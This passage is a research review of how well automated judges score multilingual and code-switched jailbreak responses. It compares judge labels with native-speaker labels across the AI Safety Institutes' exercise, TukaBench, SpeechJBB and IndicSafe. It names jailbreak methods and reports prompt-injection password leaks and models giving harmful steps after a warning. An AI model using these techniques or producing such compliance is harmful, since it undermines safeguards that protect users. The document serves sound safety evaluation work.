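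A moderation model can have a low average calibration error but still be poorly calibrated on either harmful or harmless items. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B, used as a moderator, had a calibration error of 0.03 on harmful items but 0.73 on harmless ones, because it confidently flagged so many of them. OLMo 2 7B had the lowest overall calibration error of the models ranked but the highest miss rate.

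Pooling languages can hide differences between them in the same way, which is why *On the Calibration of Massively Multilingual Language Models* (2022) trained classifiers in one language and then computed calibration error separately for each language. The closest recent evidence is from exam questions rather than safety. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) found lower accuracy in most non-English languages, and an average calibration error across languages of 21% for Qwen 2.5 and 34% for Mistral. If safety classifiers behave similarly, outputs scored "80% likely harmful" may be harmful at different rates in Telugu and English.

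### Mixed prompts are a poor substitute for mixed responses

Some current classifiers still perform poorly on code-switched prompts. In 2026, Zhao and colleagues reused Yoo and colleagues' code-switched set. If every prompt counts as harmful, their F1 scores imply that Qwen3Guard 8B caught 39% of these prompts, compared with 63% in MultiJail, the multilingual set they came from. PolyGuard caught 68% and 64%, respectively. The Qwen Team checked its training translations for accidental language mixing, which may have left Qwen3Guard with few mixed examples to learn from, while PolyGuard also learned from real conversations, but this explanation is speculative. Scores on the same 315 code-switched prompts also vary between studies. Llama Guard 3's F1 was 61% in Zhao and colleagues' test, 75% in Yang and colleagues' and 80% in Kumar and colleagues'.

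A similar weakness appears with code-mixed prompts that people wrote themselves. *Going PLACES* (2026) collected such prompts for image generators and translated the non-English parts into English. ShieldGemma passed more than 90% of the prompts in either form, but it flagged 2.13% only in English. Since it flagged fewer than 10% of the prompts in English, it missed more than a fifth of those when the languages were mixed.

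These results don't measure how well a judge scores code-switched responses, which is what a measured attack success rate (ASR) depends on. Even in a single language, how often a classifier catches harmful prompts is a poor guide to how often it catches harmful responses. On RTP-LX, Qwen3Guard's loose mode caught 35% of harmful prompts and 85% of harmful responses. On *BabelSafe*, PolyGuard caught 67% of the simplest unsafe prompts and 24% of unsafe responses. A drop in detection on code-switched prompts therefore doesn't establish the size or direction of the error in a measured ASR.

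Having native speakers check judges on real attack outputs comes closer to measuring that error, but this is mostly done one language at a time. A benchmark for code-switched responses would need human labels on refusals and deflections as well as on harmful answers, because a judge that flagged everything would get a perfect score on harmful answers alone.

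## The ten-language test by government AI institutes

In one exercise, people checked the same judge in ten languages. Singapore's AI Safety Institute led the exercise, and public bodies from Kenya, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom, France and the European Union took part. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes published the first account, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*, in February 2025, and Vij and colleagues later reported the full results.

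Nearly all the prompts were in a single language, so this was not a test of code-switched attacks. But many of the responses mixed languages, and people labelled those too.

### The set-up

The institutes tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B. The English test set had 699 prompts in five categories: privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking. The 251 jailbreak prompts were prompt injections, which are meant to override a model's earlier instructions, for example to make it reveal a password it was told to keep secret. The institutes produced over 6,000 new translated prompts.

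A third model, which Vij and colleagues do not name, was prompted to label each response as acceptable or unacceptable and to decide separately whether it was a refusal. For prompt injections, it answered a target question, such as whether the response revealed the password. Speakers of each language then labelled the same responses, and their labels overrode the judge's in the published safety results.

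According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, human reviewers found errors in the judge's results, especially in languages such as Telugu and Farsi. Before that review, the results had looked fairly similar across languages.

### Disagreement by language

Japanese, a high-resource language, is at the top of the full results. The second column gives the share of cases in which the judge and the human annotators disagreed.

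| Language of the prompt | Judge and humans differed | Responses in another language |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% | 62% in English on one set of prompts |
| Telugu | 15.0% | Over 75% in English for one model |
| Mandarin | 10.6% | Occasional |
| Farsi | 8.9% | 35% in English for one model |
| French | 8.3% | No mixed-language output reported |
| Korean | 6.7% | Some mixed-language output |
| Cantonese, English, Kiswahili, Malay | 5% or less | Common in Cantonese and Kiswahili |

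The amount of training text in a language does not explain this order, since Kiswahili has little training text but one of the lowest disagreement rates. The languages also did not share the same prompts, which complicates the comparison. Jailbreak prompts caused the most disagreement in every non-English language that included them, but Cantonese and Farsi had none. The Cantonese set contained only 148 prompts, all on privacy and intellectual property, so the low Cantonese rate might have been higher with the full set.

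A high rate also doesn't show that the judge read the language badly, because its verdict on an English response to a Telugu prompt counted towards the Telugu rate.

It is also unclear how much of the disagreement was about harm. In French, the judge and the annotators disagreed in 3% of cases about whether a response was acceptable, and in 8% of cases outside the jailbreak set about refusals. The headline disagreement rate of 8.3% is much closer to the refusal figure. Vij and colleagues define that rate only as the share of cases where the evaluations differ, so it may include responses that both the judge and the annotators considered harmless.

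### Responses that warn and then help

The judge and human annotators disagreed most often over responses that opened with a warning and then gave harmful content. In a mild example, a user has a lock of a named person's hair and asks whether it can be used for a DNA test. The model explains that the hair needs its root and must have been stored properly, mentions possible legal and ethical issues, and suggests consulting a professional. The judge passed the response because it was factual and included a warning. The human annotator marked it unacceptable because the tone and detail seemed to endorse and enable the test.

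This failure was also common in English, where privacy prompts caused the most disagreement. In one Telugu case, the prompt asked how to run a deepfake advertising campaign without the spokesperson's permission. A model replied entirely in English with step-by-step instructions and a short section on ethics at the end. The judge accepted the response because it discussed ethics. Translation could not have helped, since the response was already in English.

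In Farsi, some responses were mostly safe but contained a harmful detail. One refused to disclose defence secrets but then recommended messaging apps for sharing them. The judge passed every such response that the Canadian annotator described.

The judge also sometimes read responses to prompt injections too literally. A model told to keep the password "Delta012" secret said in French that it could not reveal the password but could remind the user that it was not "Delta012". The judge concluded that the attack had failed. In a Malay test, the target question was about the term "backpropagation", and the judge missed a response that covered related concepts without using the word.

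All these errors lower the measured ASR. The size of this effect depends partly on the human labels, because the annotators did not treat warnings consistently. The Canadian annotator for Cantonese accepted a response with details on making fake videos of a public figure because the guidelines allowed it when the response included a warning, a rule the annotator found questionable. A judge that passed that response would have agreed with the human label, so a low disagreement rate can also mean that the judge and the annotator were both lenient.

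### The Japanese counts

The published rates do not show whether the judge overstated or understated harm, but the Japanese team published its counts for 400 responses from each model. The percentages below are calculated from those counts. The prompts came from the MLCommons AILuminate benchmark and did not include the jailbreak set.

| | Judge | Annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1: unacceptable | 10% | 20% |
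| Model 2: unacceptable | 3% | 8% |
| Model 1: did not refuse | 83% | 62% |
| Model 2: did not refuse | 63% | 44% |

The judge missed 40 of Model 1's 81 unacceptable responses and 19 of Model 2's 30. It raised no false alarms on the other 689 responses. Its sensitivity was therefore about 47% and its specificity was 100%, so it understated the share of harmful responses by about 49% for Model 1 and 63% for Model 2.

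The direction of the bias depended on which of the judge's two labels a tester used. A tester who counted every response except a refusal as a success would have drawn the opposite conclusion, because the judge missed 159 responses that annotators considered refusals. These misses made both models look about 20 points more compliant than they were.

These counts do not show the direction of the judge's errors in other languages. In Kiswahili, the judge passed some borderline responses but also marked some safe ones as unacceptable. One user asked what to do after someone hacked their online tax account, and the model explained how to view the account's transactions. The judge labelled this response unacceptable. It did not answer the question, but the annotators treated it as safe.

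The judge flagged a Farsi story about a character with an Afghan name who defends his town with illegal ammunition, but accepted an English version about a character called Caleb. The Canadian team suggests that cultural associations influenced the verdict, though the two stories were separate responses and may have differed in other ways.

### Mixed languages, gibberish and indirect refusals

When responding in Malay, the models drifted towards Indonesian, English and even Japanese. A Korean response about trademarks had the word for "understand" in Chinese characters. Farsi responses sometimes contained English or Cyrillic text, and Telugu ones included Devanagari, Cyrillic and Chinese characters.

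The Canadian team counted which languages two models used to answer Cantonese prompts. Neither model often responded entirely in Cantonese. One responded entirely in English to 50% of prompts, entirely in Mandarin to 42%, and in a mixture of Cantonese and Mandarin to 7%. The other model's figures were 3%, 43% and 42%.

The criteria for acceptability covered harm, not language, so a response in the wrong language could still be acceptable. The test is therefore a rare case in which both people and a judge labelled naturally occurring mixed-language responses. But Vij and colleagues do not report disagreement between people and the judge separately for these responses, so the results do not show whether the judge was worse at labelling them.

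Some mixed responses were also nonsense. Asked in Telugu whether a man was someone's biological parent, a model produced an incoherent biography in Telugu, then switched to English and discussed Reykjavik and the actress Reese Witherspoon. During the exercise, the institutes introduced an "N.A." label for cases that did not fit the original labels, but the Telugu annotator still marked many irrelevant responses as harmless. That label is correct if the tester wants to know whether the response enabled harm, but it can make a model that misunderstood the request appear to have strong safeguards.

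The judge often failed to detect invented material. In Malay, for example, it missed a reference to a non-existent "Bocor" ("leak") button. Vij and colleagues recommend separate labels for hallucinations, off-topic text, gibberish and mixed languages, which would let testers count these responses separately from refusals.

Indirect refusals caused a different problem. In the exercise, responses in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi tended to avoid a blunt "no", which can seem impolite. A Farsi response might explain the issue first and decline later, or offer a legal alternative without declining. The judge detected Farsi refusals only when they came at the beginning of the response. In Kiswahili, it even labelled a response that opened with "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't") as not a refusal.

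People also found these cases difficult. Some Mandarin responses pointed out that an activity was illegal and suggested a lawful alternative without refusing outright. Under the guidelines, these responses were acceptable but were not refusals, and the Australian team thought annotators might disagree over this distinction.

### Human labels that were not independent

The annotators could see the judge's verdicts. The sample annotation sheet puts the judge's label and reasoning to the left of the column for the human label. It also has a column for explaining disagreements with the judge, so agreeing took less work. The Japanese team confirms that its annotators had access to the automated results and recommends hiding them in future. Korean reviewers sometimes reconsidered their own judgment after reading the judge's output.

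This probably made the disagreement rates too low. Some annotators may also have relied on the judge more than others, which would distort the comparison between languages.

Few annotators were available to correct such effects. Telugu and Farsi each had only one. Korea had four reviewers, but they often disagreed and sometimes changed their own labels on a second reading. Differences between national teams also affected the results. The English and French annotators saw similar responses about disabling copyright protection, but only the French annotator considered the detail actionable.

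The published results come from one run per language. The institutes compared three runs in English and two in Japanese and found them consistent enough, so the single run is a smaller concern than the annotation. Using one unnamed judge is a bigger limitation, because other researchers cannot repeat the test with the same model, and a judge chosen by early 2025 may make different errors from a current one.

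### The later test of judges on AI agents

The same network then tested judges on agents, which are models that can use tools such as email or file search to carry out tasks. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu. The tasks concerned fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two judges scored the full record of each task, including tool calls.

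A large closed-weight judge disagreed with human annotators on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language. A smaller open-weight judge, whose developer lists support only for English, disagreed on 23% to 41%. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. These rates are higher than in the earlier exercise, but the tasks and models were different. After feedback from the previous round, the institutes had moved the judges' verdicts off the main annotation sheet, which may have made the human labels more independent. Annotators may still have seen the verdicts, since the account also describes them as "available as a reference".

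Both judges were usually more lenient than people. For example, when an agent started a malicious task and then paused to ask a question, people failed it but a judge might pass it. In one case, people labelled an agent's English response and its Telugu equivalent as harmful, but the smaller judge failed only the English one. The Canadian team also looked for cases where people gave the Farsi and English versions the same label but a judge did not. These made up 5% of cases for the larger judge and 15% for the smaller one.

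Mandarin was an exception in that both judges were stricter than people. The Australian team attributes some of the disagreement there to technical failures that people labelled "NA", a label the judges did not have. The main disagreement rates exclude such cases.

The Japanese team again published enough detail to show the direction of the errors. The table gives the share of openly malicious tasks that each agent handled safely, as rated by people and by one automated judge.

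| | English: people | English: judge | Japanese: people | Japanese: judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 49% | 66% | 44% | 58% |
| Second agent | 33% | 53% | 27% | 33% |

The judge made both agents look safer in both languages. For the second agent, it was much more lenient in English, so it made the agent's safety advantage in English look like 19 points instead of 6. These gaps are rough estimates because there were only 93 malicious tasks per language.

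The errors reversed for the first agent when the malicious instruction was hidden in material the agent read, such as a file. People passed 66% of these tasks in English and 58% in Japanese, while the judge passed 26% and 29%. A correction based on the openly malicious tasks would have made these results less accurate.

Agents also drifted between languages. One agent's output matched the language of the task in about half of the Telugu cases and 71% of the Hindi ones. In the Kiswahili fraud tasks, the Kenyan team attributed 10.4% of errors to language mismatches, mostly responses in English that should have been in Kiswahili. The 10.4% figure links drift to scoring problems, but it is not an error rate for mixed-language responses.

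*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that the lead institutes ran the models and built the analysis tools in every joint exercise. Kenya wrote new fraud tasks for the agent test but did not run models, and Kiswahili was among the languages with the least reliable scoring. The network's later guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), tells evaluators to validate automated scoring against human judgments on a representative sample and to check the grader for bias, but it excludes red-team tests, which include jailbreak tests.

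## Native-speaker audits of judges in jailbreak benchmarks

The annotators in the government exercise could see the judge's verdicts, which probably raised agreement. Some jailbreak benchmarks provide a better check on the judge because native speakers label the responses independently. For *TukaBench*, Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026) had three native speakers label each of 1,500 responses in six African languages. The judge, GPT-4.1, matched their majority label 80% of the time in Swahili but only 57% in Amharic.

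### Prompts and labels in TukaBench

Akinode and colleagues released the benchmark in June 2026 and revised it in September. It covers Amharic, Chichewa, Hausa, Igbo, isiXhosa, Swahili and Yorùbá. One set of prompts contains translations of the 100 harmful requests in the English benchmark JailbreakBench, and another contains versions of those requests adapted to African settings. Data collectors in Nigeria wrote 343 more requests in English, such as one about forging results from a West African exam board, and translators put these into each language. A final set mixes the translations with English.

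The judge receives the English version of the prompt and the model's response, and chooses one of three labels:

- jailbroken: the model complied and produced the harmful content
- refused: the model clearly declined
- deflected: the response was irrelevant, incomplete or evasive

The third label separates a model that recognised a harmful request from one that didn't understand it.

Giving the judge the English prompt could cause errors of its own. Translators localised some names, for example by replacing a Nigerian city with a Kenyan one in Swahili. A judge that compares an answer about the Kenyan city with a prompt about the Nigerian one might wrongly mark the answer as off target.

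For the audit, five models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Grok-3, Grok-4 and DeepSeek 3.2) answered the same 50 harmful prompts in every language except isiXhosa. Akinode and colleagues treated the label that at least two of the three annotators chose as correct, and excluded responses on which all three disagreed.

### Agreement by language

The September revision added two newer judges, Gemini 3.5 and Opus 5. The table shows how often each judge matched the human majority and which label people used most.

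| Language | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 3.5 | Opus 5 | Most common human label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 79.8% | 75.3% | 72.0% | Refused (62%) |
| Hausa | 69.5% | 75.7% | 73.6% | Jailbroken (48%) |
| Chichewa | 66.1% | 71.2% | 67.6% | Jailbroken (42%) |
| Yorùbá | 60.6% | 67.3% | 69.0% | Deflected (39%) |
| Igbo | 57.8% | 64.7% | 67.1% | Deflected (51%) |
| Amharic | 57.0% | 62.6% | 60.1% | Deflected (63%) |
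| Average | 65.1% | 69.5% | 68.2% | |

The newer judges gained only three or four points on average. Both did better than GPT-4.1 in five languages but worse in Swahili, its best language, which partly explains why the gap between the best and worst languages narrowed. The percentages for Opus 5 imply that it labelled fewer responses than the other two judges, so the comparison is not exact.

In Amharic, GPT-4.1 matched the human majority no more often than a rule that labelled every response as deflected, which would have matched at least 57% of the time. In Swahili, labelling every response as refused would have matched 60% to 64% of the time, and GPT-4.1 beat that by 16 to 20 points. In Yorùbá, it beat the best constant label by at least as much, even though its raw agreement was 19 points lower than in Swahili. Much of the difference in raw agreement between Swahili and Yorùbá may therefore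 come from the mix of responses.

Agreement also depended on which model wrote the response. GPT-4.1's labels matched human labels on 71% to 72% of responses from Grok-4 and GPT-5.2, but on only 60% to 62% of responses from the other three models. People labelled about 52% of the first two models' responses as refusals, compared with 22% to 25% for the others. Refusals seem to be easier to label, so an audit of a well-defended model will probably overestimate how well the same judge works on a less defended one. Model and language together made a large difference, with GPT-4.1 matching human labels on 85% of Grok-4's Swahili responses but 45% of GPT-4o's Igbo responses.

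Akinode and colleagues suggest that the Ge'ez script makes Amharic harder to judge, since judges did worse in Amharic than in languages with fewer resources. But Amharic is the only language in the benchmark that doesn't use Latin letters, so the effect of its script can't be separated from the effects of its other differences. For example, the three annotators all chose different labels for 36 of the 250 Amharic responses, compared with 4 to 14 in each of the other languages. Excluding those 36 removes the worst cases, but the remaining Amharic labels may still be less reliable.

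The Igbo results are stronger evidence that the judge, GPT-4.1, was itself at fault. The annotators split three ways on only 4 responses, yet GPT-4.1 disagreed with the majority 42% of the time.

### Whether GPT-4.1 counted too many jailbreaks or too few

An agreement rate limits the size of a judge's bias but does not show its direction. In Amharic, people labelled 22% of the audited responses as jailbroken. With 57% agreement, GPT-4.1 could have reported an ASR anywhere from zero to more than 50% on the same responses.

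The direction has to be inferred because Akinode and colleagues report GPT-4.1's rates for the full prompt sets, not for the 50 audited prompts. The table below averages rates across the four audited models that also appear in the revised results (GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Grok-3 and DeepSeek 3.2). The GPT-4.1 columns give the lowest and highest averages across the three single-language sets of harmful prompts.

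| Language | Jailbroken: people | Jailbroken: GPT-4.1 | Refused: people | Refused: GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 50% | 16–22% | 40% | 62–77% |
| Chichewa | 48% | 17–24% | 29% | 56–72% |
| Yorùbá | 35% | 22–29% | 22% | 51–62% |
| Swahili | 32% | 12–23% | 58% | 66–85% |
| Igbo | 27% | 19–25% | 20% | 57–75% |
| Amharic | 25% | 15–25% | 15% | 43–77% |

GPT-4.1 probably understated the attack success rate in Hausa and Chichewa, where the human annotators' rate was at least twice the judge's on any prompt set. The choice of prompts may account for part of the gap. In Hausa the gap is at least 28 percentage points, but the judge and the annotators disagreed on only 29% of these four models' audited responses, so nearly every disagreement would have to be a jailbreak the judge missed to produce the whole gap.

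The evidence for Yorùbá and Swahili points the same way but is weaker. The two sets of figures for Igbo and Amharic are so close that the bias could be in either direction. There is no sign of overstatement in any of the six languages.

In Igbo and Amharic, the larger gap between human and judge labels is in refusals. People labelled 4% of GPT-4o's Igbo responses as refusals, while GPT-4.1, the judge, labelled at least 52% on every prompt set. The judge most likely counted many deflections as refusals. These errors lower the agreement rate but don't change the ASR, since neither label counts as a success.

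In Hausa, by contrast, GPT-4.1's agreement with people was the second highest of the six languages, yet its errors seem to have distorted the attack success rate most. A tester who used agreement rates to decide which languages needed correction would have started with Amharic and Igbo rather than Hausa.

### What a low ASR means when models deflect

Across the models in the revised results, refusal and deflection rates differed more between English and the African languages than ASR did. Average ASR was 15.8% in English and 17.2% in the African languages, while refusals fell from 78.1% to 62.7% and deflections rose from 6.1% to 20.1%. GPT-3.5 is an extreme case, with refusals falling from 56.3% to 17.8% while ASR stayed about the same (39.9% in English and 38.1% in the African languages).

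Human reviewers labeled 22% of the Igbo responses and 29% of the Swahili responses as jailbroken, so a test that reported only attack success rate would rank the models as safer in Igbo. That ranking could mislead, because the models refused 62% of the harmful requests in Swahili but only 27% in Igbo. About half of the Igbo responses were deflections.

Results on harmless prompts support the view that many deflections are failures of comprehension. GPT-4o deflected 13% of harmless requests in English, 39% in Amharic and 40% in Yorùbá. It had no safety reason to deflect most of these requests.

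A model that deflects because it misunderstands may comply once it understands. On the locally written Amharic prompts, Grok-3 deflected 50.1% of the time and had an attack success rate (ASR) of 13.1%, while the newer Grok-4.3 deflected 27.4% of the time and had an ASR of 18.4%. The newer model had a lower ASR on most of the other prompts, so better comprehension doesn't always lead to more harm.

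Attackers can also convert deflections into harmful answers. Akinode and colleagues tested Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which replaces some of a prompt's letters with random characters and then gradually removes the noise. GPT-4o's measured ASR on JailbreakBench prompts translated into Amharic rose from 22% to 69%. The attack keeps the prompt variants that the judge labels jailbroken, so it may also keep some that the judge mislabeled. The 69% figure is very uncertain because the judge, GPT-4.1, had matched people's labels on only 52% of GPT-4o's Amharic responses to unmodified prompts, and nobody checked its labels on responses to the attacked ones.

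Akinode and colleagues recommend reporting jailbroken and deflected responses together as well as separately. By the human labels, the combined rate was 38% in Swahili and 85% in Amharic, which matches the expectation that models have weaker safeguards in languages they understand less well. But the combined rate gives irrelevant text the same weight as harmful instructions. Because it counts every response that isn't a refusal, it will also be too low if the judge mistakes deflections for refusals, as GPT-4.1 appears to do often in Igbo and Amharic. Publishing the jailbroken, deflected and refused shares lets readers see where the results are uncertain.

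### Code-switched prompts without human labels

A language model for African languages generated the code-switched prompts from three examples per language, and human annotators corrected them. Each prompt combines English with one other language, as many bilingual speakers do, whereas the prompts of Yoo and colleagues mix ten languages.

In tests of 12 models in six languages, mixing in English reduced deflection for ten and increased it for two. ASR rose for only four of the 12. GPT-4o's deflection rate fell from about 22% to 13%, but its ASR also fell slightly, from 26% to 24%, so refusals replaced most of the former deflections. Gemini 3.1 Pro's deflection rate dropped from about 60% to 9%, and its ASR rose from 3% to 27%.

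Akinode and colleagues conclude that the English words help models understand the request, and a model's safety training then determines whether it refuses or complies. This fits the two examples above, but it relies entirely on GPT-4.1's labels. All 1,500 responses that the annotators labelled were to single-language prompts, so none came from the code-switched set.

The judge's accuracy may also have changed with the prompts. If mixed prompts led models to respond with more English, GPT-4.1 may have labelled those responses more accurately, and some of the apparent fall in deflection could come from a change in the judge's errors. The same annotators could test this by labelling responses to mixed versions of the 50 audited prompts.

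### Judging responses to code-switched speech

In *SpeechJBB*, Ceccatelli, Jeon and Adelani (2026) had people label responses to spoken, code-switched prompts. They translated the JailbreakBench requests from English into French, German, Italian and Spanish, and mixed the five languages in pairs. In each mixed prompt, 40% to 60% of the words came from the second language. They used a speech synthesiser to turn the prompts into audio and tested nine models that accept audio input.

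GPT-4.1 was again the judge, with the same three labels defined differently. A response counted as jailbroken if it was on topic, helped with the harmful goal and contained no explicit refusal. Only off-topic responses counted as deflected, so an evasive but relevant answer could be a deflection in *TukaBench* and a jailbreak here. Empty responses counted as refusals.

Two annotators, both native speakers of English, German and Italian, each labelled 180 responses. Ceccatelli and colleagues compared the judge with each annotator, which gives 360 comparisons.

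| | Human: refused | Human: deflected | Human: jailbroken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: refused | 106 | 12 | 2 |
| Judge: deflected | 1 | 103 | 16 |
| Judge: jailbroken | 0 | 23 | 97 |

The judge agreed with the annotators in 85% of comparisons, close to the 86.7% rate at which the annotators agreed with each other. It matched one annotator 89.4% of the time and the other 80.6%.

Confusions between deflected and jailbroken responses made up 39 of the judge's 54 disagreements with the annotators. The annotators also disagreed with each other on 24 responses, 21 of them over this same boundary. The judge and the annotators confused a refusal with a jailbreak in only two comparisons.

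Ceccatelli and colleagues argue that these errors do not affect the distinction between refusing and complying, which their findings emphasise. That is fair for their refusal rates, but an ASR counts as a success every deflection that the judge mistakes for a jailbreak. The annotators disagreed with about a fifth of the judge's "jailbroken" labels. The sample contained equal numbers of each judge label, although refusals made up about three quarters of all responses, so estimating the net bias in the ASR requires reweighting the table.

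Agreement varied with the language of the prompt. Each row below covers 45 responses.

| Type of prompt | Judge and human agreed | Two humans agreed |
|---|---|---|
| One language | 87.8% | 88.9% |
| English mixed with German or Italian | 92.2% | 86.7% |
| German mixed with Italian | 76.7% | 84.4% |
| With invented words added | 83.3% | 86.7% |

The judge did best on mixtures that included English and worst on those that did not, but with 45 responses per row, chance could explain much of the difference. Moderation classifiers showed a similar pattern on mixed prompts, possibly because they recognised a few English words.

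Ceccatelli and colleagues attribute the low agreement with the judge on German mixed with Italian to ambiguous responses, since the annotators also agreed with each other least often there. Ambiguity can't be the whole explanation if we take the figures at face value, because agreement between the annotators fell by 4.5 points, or two responses, from the first row to the third, while agreement with the judge fell by 11 points.

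The judge performed worst in the condition that produced the study's main result about ASR. The average ASR was 16.4% for prompts in one language, 17.0% for mixtures with English and 20.9% for mixtures without it. If a fifth of the jailbroken labels for mixtures without English were wrong, those errors would account for about 4 of the 20.9 points, nearly as much as the increase over single-language prompts. Missed jailbreaks would offset some of that. Deflections also rose from 2.0% to 9.3%, which gave the judge more chances to confuse deflections with jailbreaks.

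Refusals fell from 81.5% for prompts in one language to 69.8% for mixtures without English. This result is more reliable because the judge rarely confused refusals with the other labels.

The study does not report which languages the models answered in. If they usually replied in a single language, even this audit tested few code-switched responses. The annotators also checked no French or Spanish outputs, so seven of the ten mixed pairs include a language they didn't check. They checked no low-resource languages either, because the benchmark includes only widely used European ones.

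### The IndicSafe audit in twelve languages

The audit of 400 responses described earlier was the smaller of two in *IndicSafe*. In the larger one, 18 bilingual annotators labelled 3,000 responses as safe, unsafe, refusal or ambiguous. The responses were a 5% sample balanced across 12 South Asian languages, ten models and nine prompt categories. Cohen's kappa between the annotators and the judge, GPT-4o, averaged 0.64 across categories and 0.63 across languages.

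| Language | Kappa | Language | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 0.69 | Kannada | 0.63 |
| Bengali | 0.67 | Telugu | 0.63 |
| Marathi | 0.65 | Odia | 0.61 |
| Urdu | 0.65 | Malayalam | 0.61 |
| Tamil | 0.64 | Punjabi | 0.60 |
| Gujarati | 0.63 | Nepali | 0.57 |

The differences between languages are modest. With about 250 responses per language, each kappa has a standard error of roughly 0.04, so the scores of most neighbouring languages in the table are statistically indistinguishable. The gap between Hindi and Nepali is probably real, and since both use the Devanagari script, it suggests that script alone does not determine how well a judge performs.

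*IndicSafe*'s tokeniser check provides weaker evidence about script. Two multilingual tokenisers recognised every character in a sample of 5,000 prompts, but GPT-4o, the judge, uses neither, so the result doesn't show how it processed the text.

Agreement between annotators was about 0.67, so the judge agreed with them nearly as well as they agreed with each other. It agreed with them most on harmful instructions (0.71) and health misinformation (0.70), and least on deliberately tricky prompts (0.56). The result for harmful instructions is encouraging for testers who use GPT-4o as a judge in these languages, because that category is closest to a jailbreak test.

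Using four labels may also have understated how well the judge recognised harm. Both the judge's instructions and the annotators' guidelines let "safe" include an appropriate refusal, although "refusal" was a separate label. Two raters could therefore label the same polite refusal differently while agreeing that it was harmless. When *IndicSafe* gave partial credit for near misses, overall kappa rose to 0.67. Kappa rose most for misinformation, from 0.59 to as high as 0.71, but fell slightly for hate speech.

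The guidelines may also explain part of the bias in the smaller audit, where the judge's misses outnumbered its false alarms. They told annotators to label a response unsafe if it felt "60/40 unsafe", but the judge's instructions had no such rule. If the smaller audit followed the same guidelines, some misses may be borderline responses that only the annotators were told to label unsafe. The guidelines also suggested using Google Translate where necessary, so some labels may not reflect a fluent reading of the original.

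### Why agreement looks good in some audits and poor in others

Kappa and raw agreement measure different things, so a kappa of 0.64 can't be compared directly with an agreement rate of 65%. If *IndicSafe*'s annotators used each of the four labels about as often as the judge did across the benchmark, a kappa of 0.64 corresponds to raw agreement of about 76%. GPT-4.1's 80% agreement in Swahili, its best African language, corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.6, which is close to the average for the South Asian languages.

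Measured agreement also depends on the number of labels. In the speech audit, the judge agreed with people on 85% of 360 comparisons when there were three labels. Agreement on the same comparisons rises to 89% if the labels are reduced to jailbroken or not, and to 96% if they are reduced to refused or not. The government exercise reported disagreement of 5% or less in Kiswahili, compared with 20% for GPT-4.1 in *TukaBench*, but annotators in the government exercise could see the judge's verdicts and used labels that did not separate out deflections.

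Including responses that are easy to label also raises agreement. A quarter of the prompts in *IndicSafe* were harmless questions, such as one about the capital of Kerala, while people in the African audit labelled only responses to harmful requests. Models refused only about a third of those requests, and another third of the responses were deflections. The audited languages also differ in how much text is available to train judges, with far more in Hindi, German and Italian than in Igbo or Chichewa.

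A pooled average can hide most of this variation. In the African audit, GPT-4.1's overall agreement is 65%, but it ranges from 45% to 85% depending on the responding model and the language. Gemini 3.5's average is higher, but its range is just as wide, from 46% on DeepSeek's Igbo responses to 90% on GPT-4o's Hausa ones. Even in the speech audit, overall agreement is 85%, eight points higher than for German mixed with Italian. The lower figure is the better guide to how a judge will perform on mixed-language text without English.

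## The same attack outputs scored by different methods

Testers can check a judge without human labels by scoring the same attack outputs with several methods and seeing whether the conclusion changes. If the same attack or language looks most dangerous under every method, the choice of judge probably did not produce that result. If the order changes, at least one method is wrong or the methods define success differently, but the comparison alone does not show which.

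### A translation attack that ranks both first and last

In October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues used 50 harmful English requests to test eight attacks on three open-weight models: Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B. They scored the outputs with a keyword judge, a fine-tuned classifier and a prompted judge. The classifier, trained on people's preferences between pairs of responses, gave each response a risk score, and scores above 0.5 counted as successful attacks. The prompted judge, Qwen3 30B, applied the StrongREJECT rubric with the same threshold.

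One attack translated each request into Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani, then translated the responses back into English for scoring. The table pools results from the three models, so each figure covers 150 request-model pairs.

| Attack | Keyword judge | Classifier | Prompted judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR (a second model rewords the request) | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
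| Rewriting (the tested model rewords it) | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| DeepInception (nested fiction) | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| GCG (added characters) | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| AutoDAN (genetic search) | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| Persuasive prompts | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Harmful examples placed before the request | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |
| No attack | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

The low-resource-language attack ranked first under the keyword judge and the classifier but last under the prompted judge. The prompted judge scored it below the unmodified requests, although the attack had four chances per request and the unmodified requests had one.

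Nguyen and colleagues found a likely cause when they read Vicuna's final responses. In 31 of 50 cases, the model had translated the request back into English instead of answering it, probably because it treated translation as the task. When asked for a letter making false accusations to someone's employer, for example, it returned a garbled English version of the request.

Such a response contains no refusal phrase, so the keyword judge counts it as a success. The classifier counted 40 of Vicuna's 50 responses as successes. The researchers' description suggests that they read these 40 responses, and if so, at least 21 were only translations. Under the StrongREJECT instructions, the judge should treat a response with no relevant content as a refusal. The prompted judge's low figure is therefore the most believable of the three for Vicuna, though nobody reviewed the other two models' responses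 in the same way.

None of the three methods consistently produces the lowest success rate, and the keyword judge does not always produce the highest. DeepInception's success rate was 0% under the classifier and 37.3% under the prompted judge. On Vicuna, persuasive prompts scored 92% by keywords and 100% by the prompted judge. The keyword score can be lower when a response contains a refusal phrase but still answers the request.

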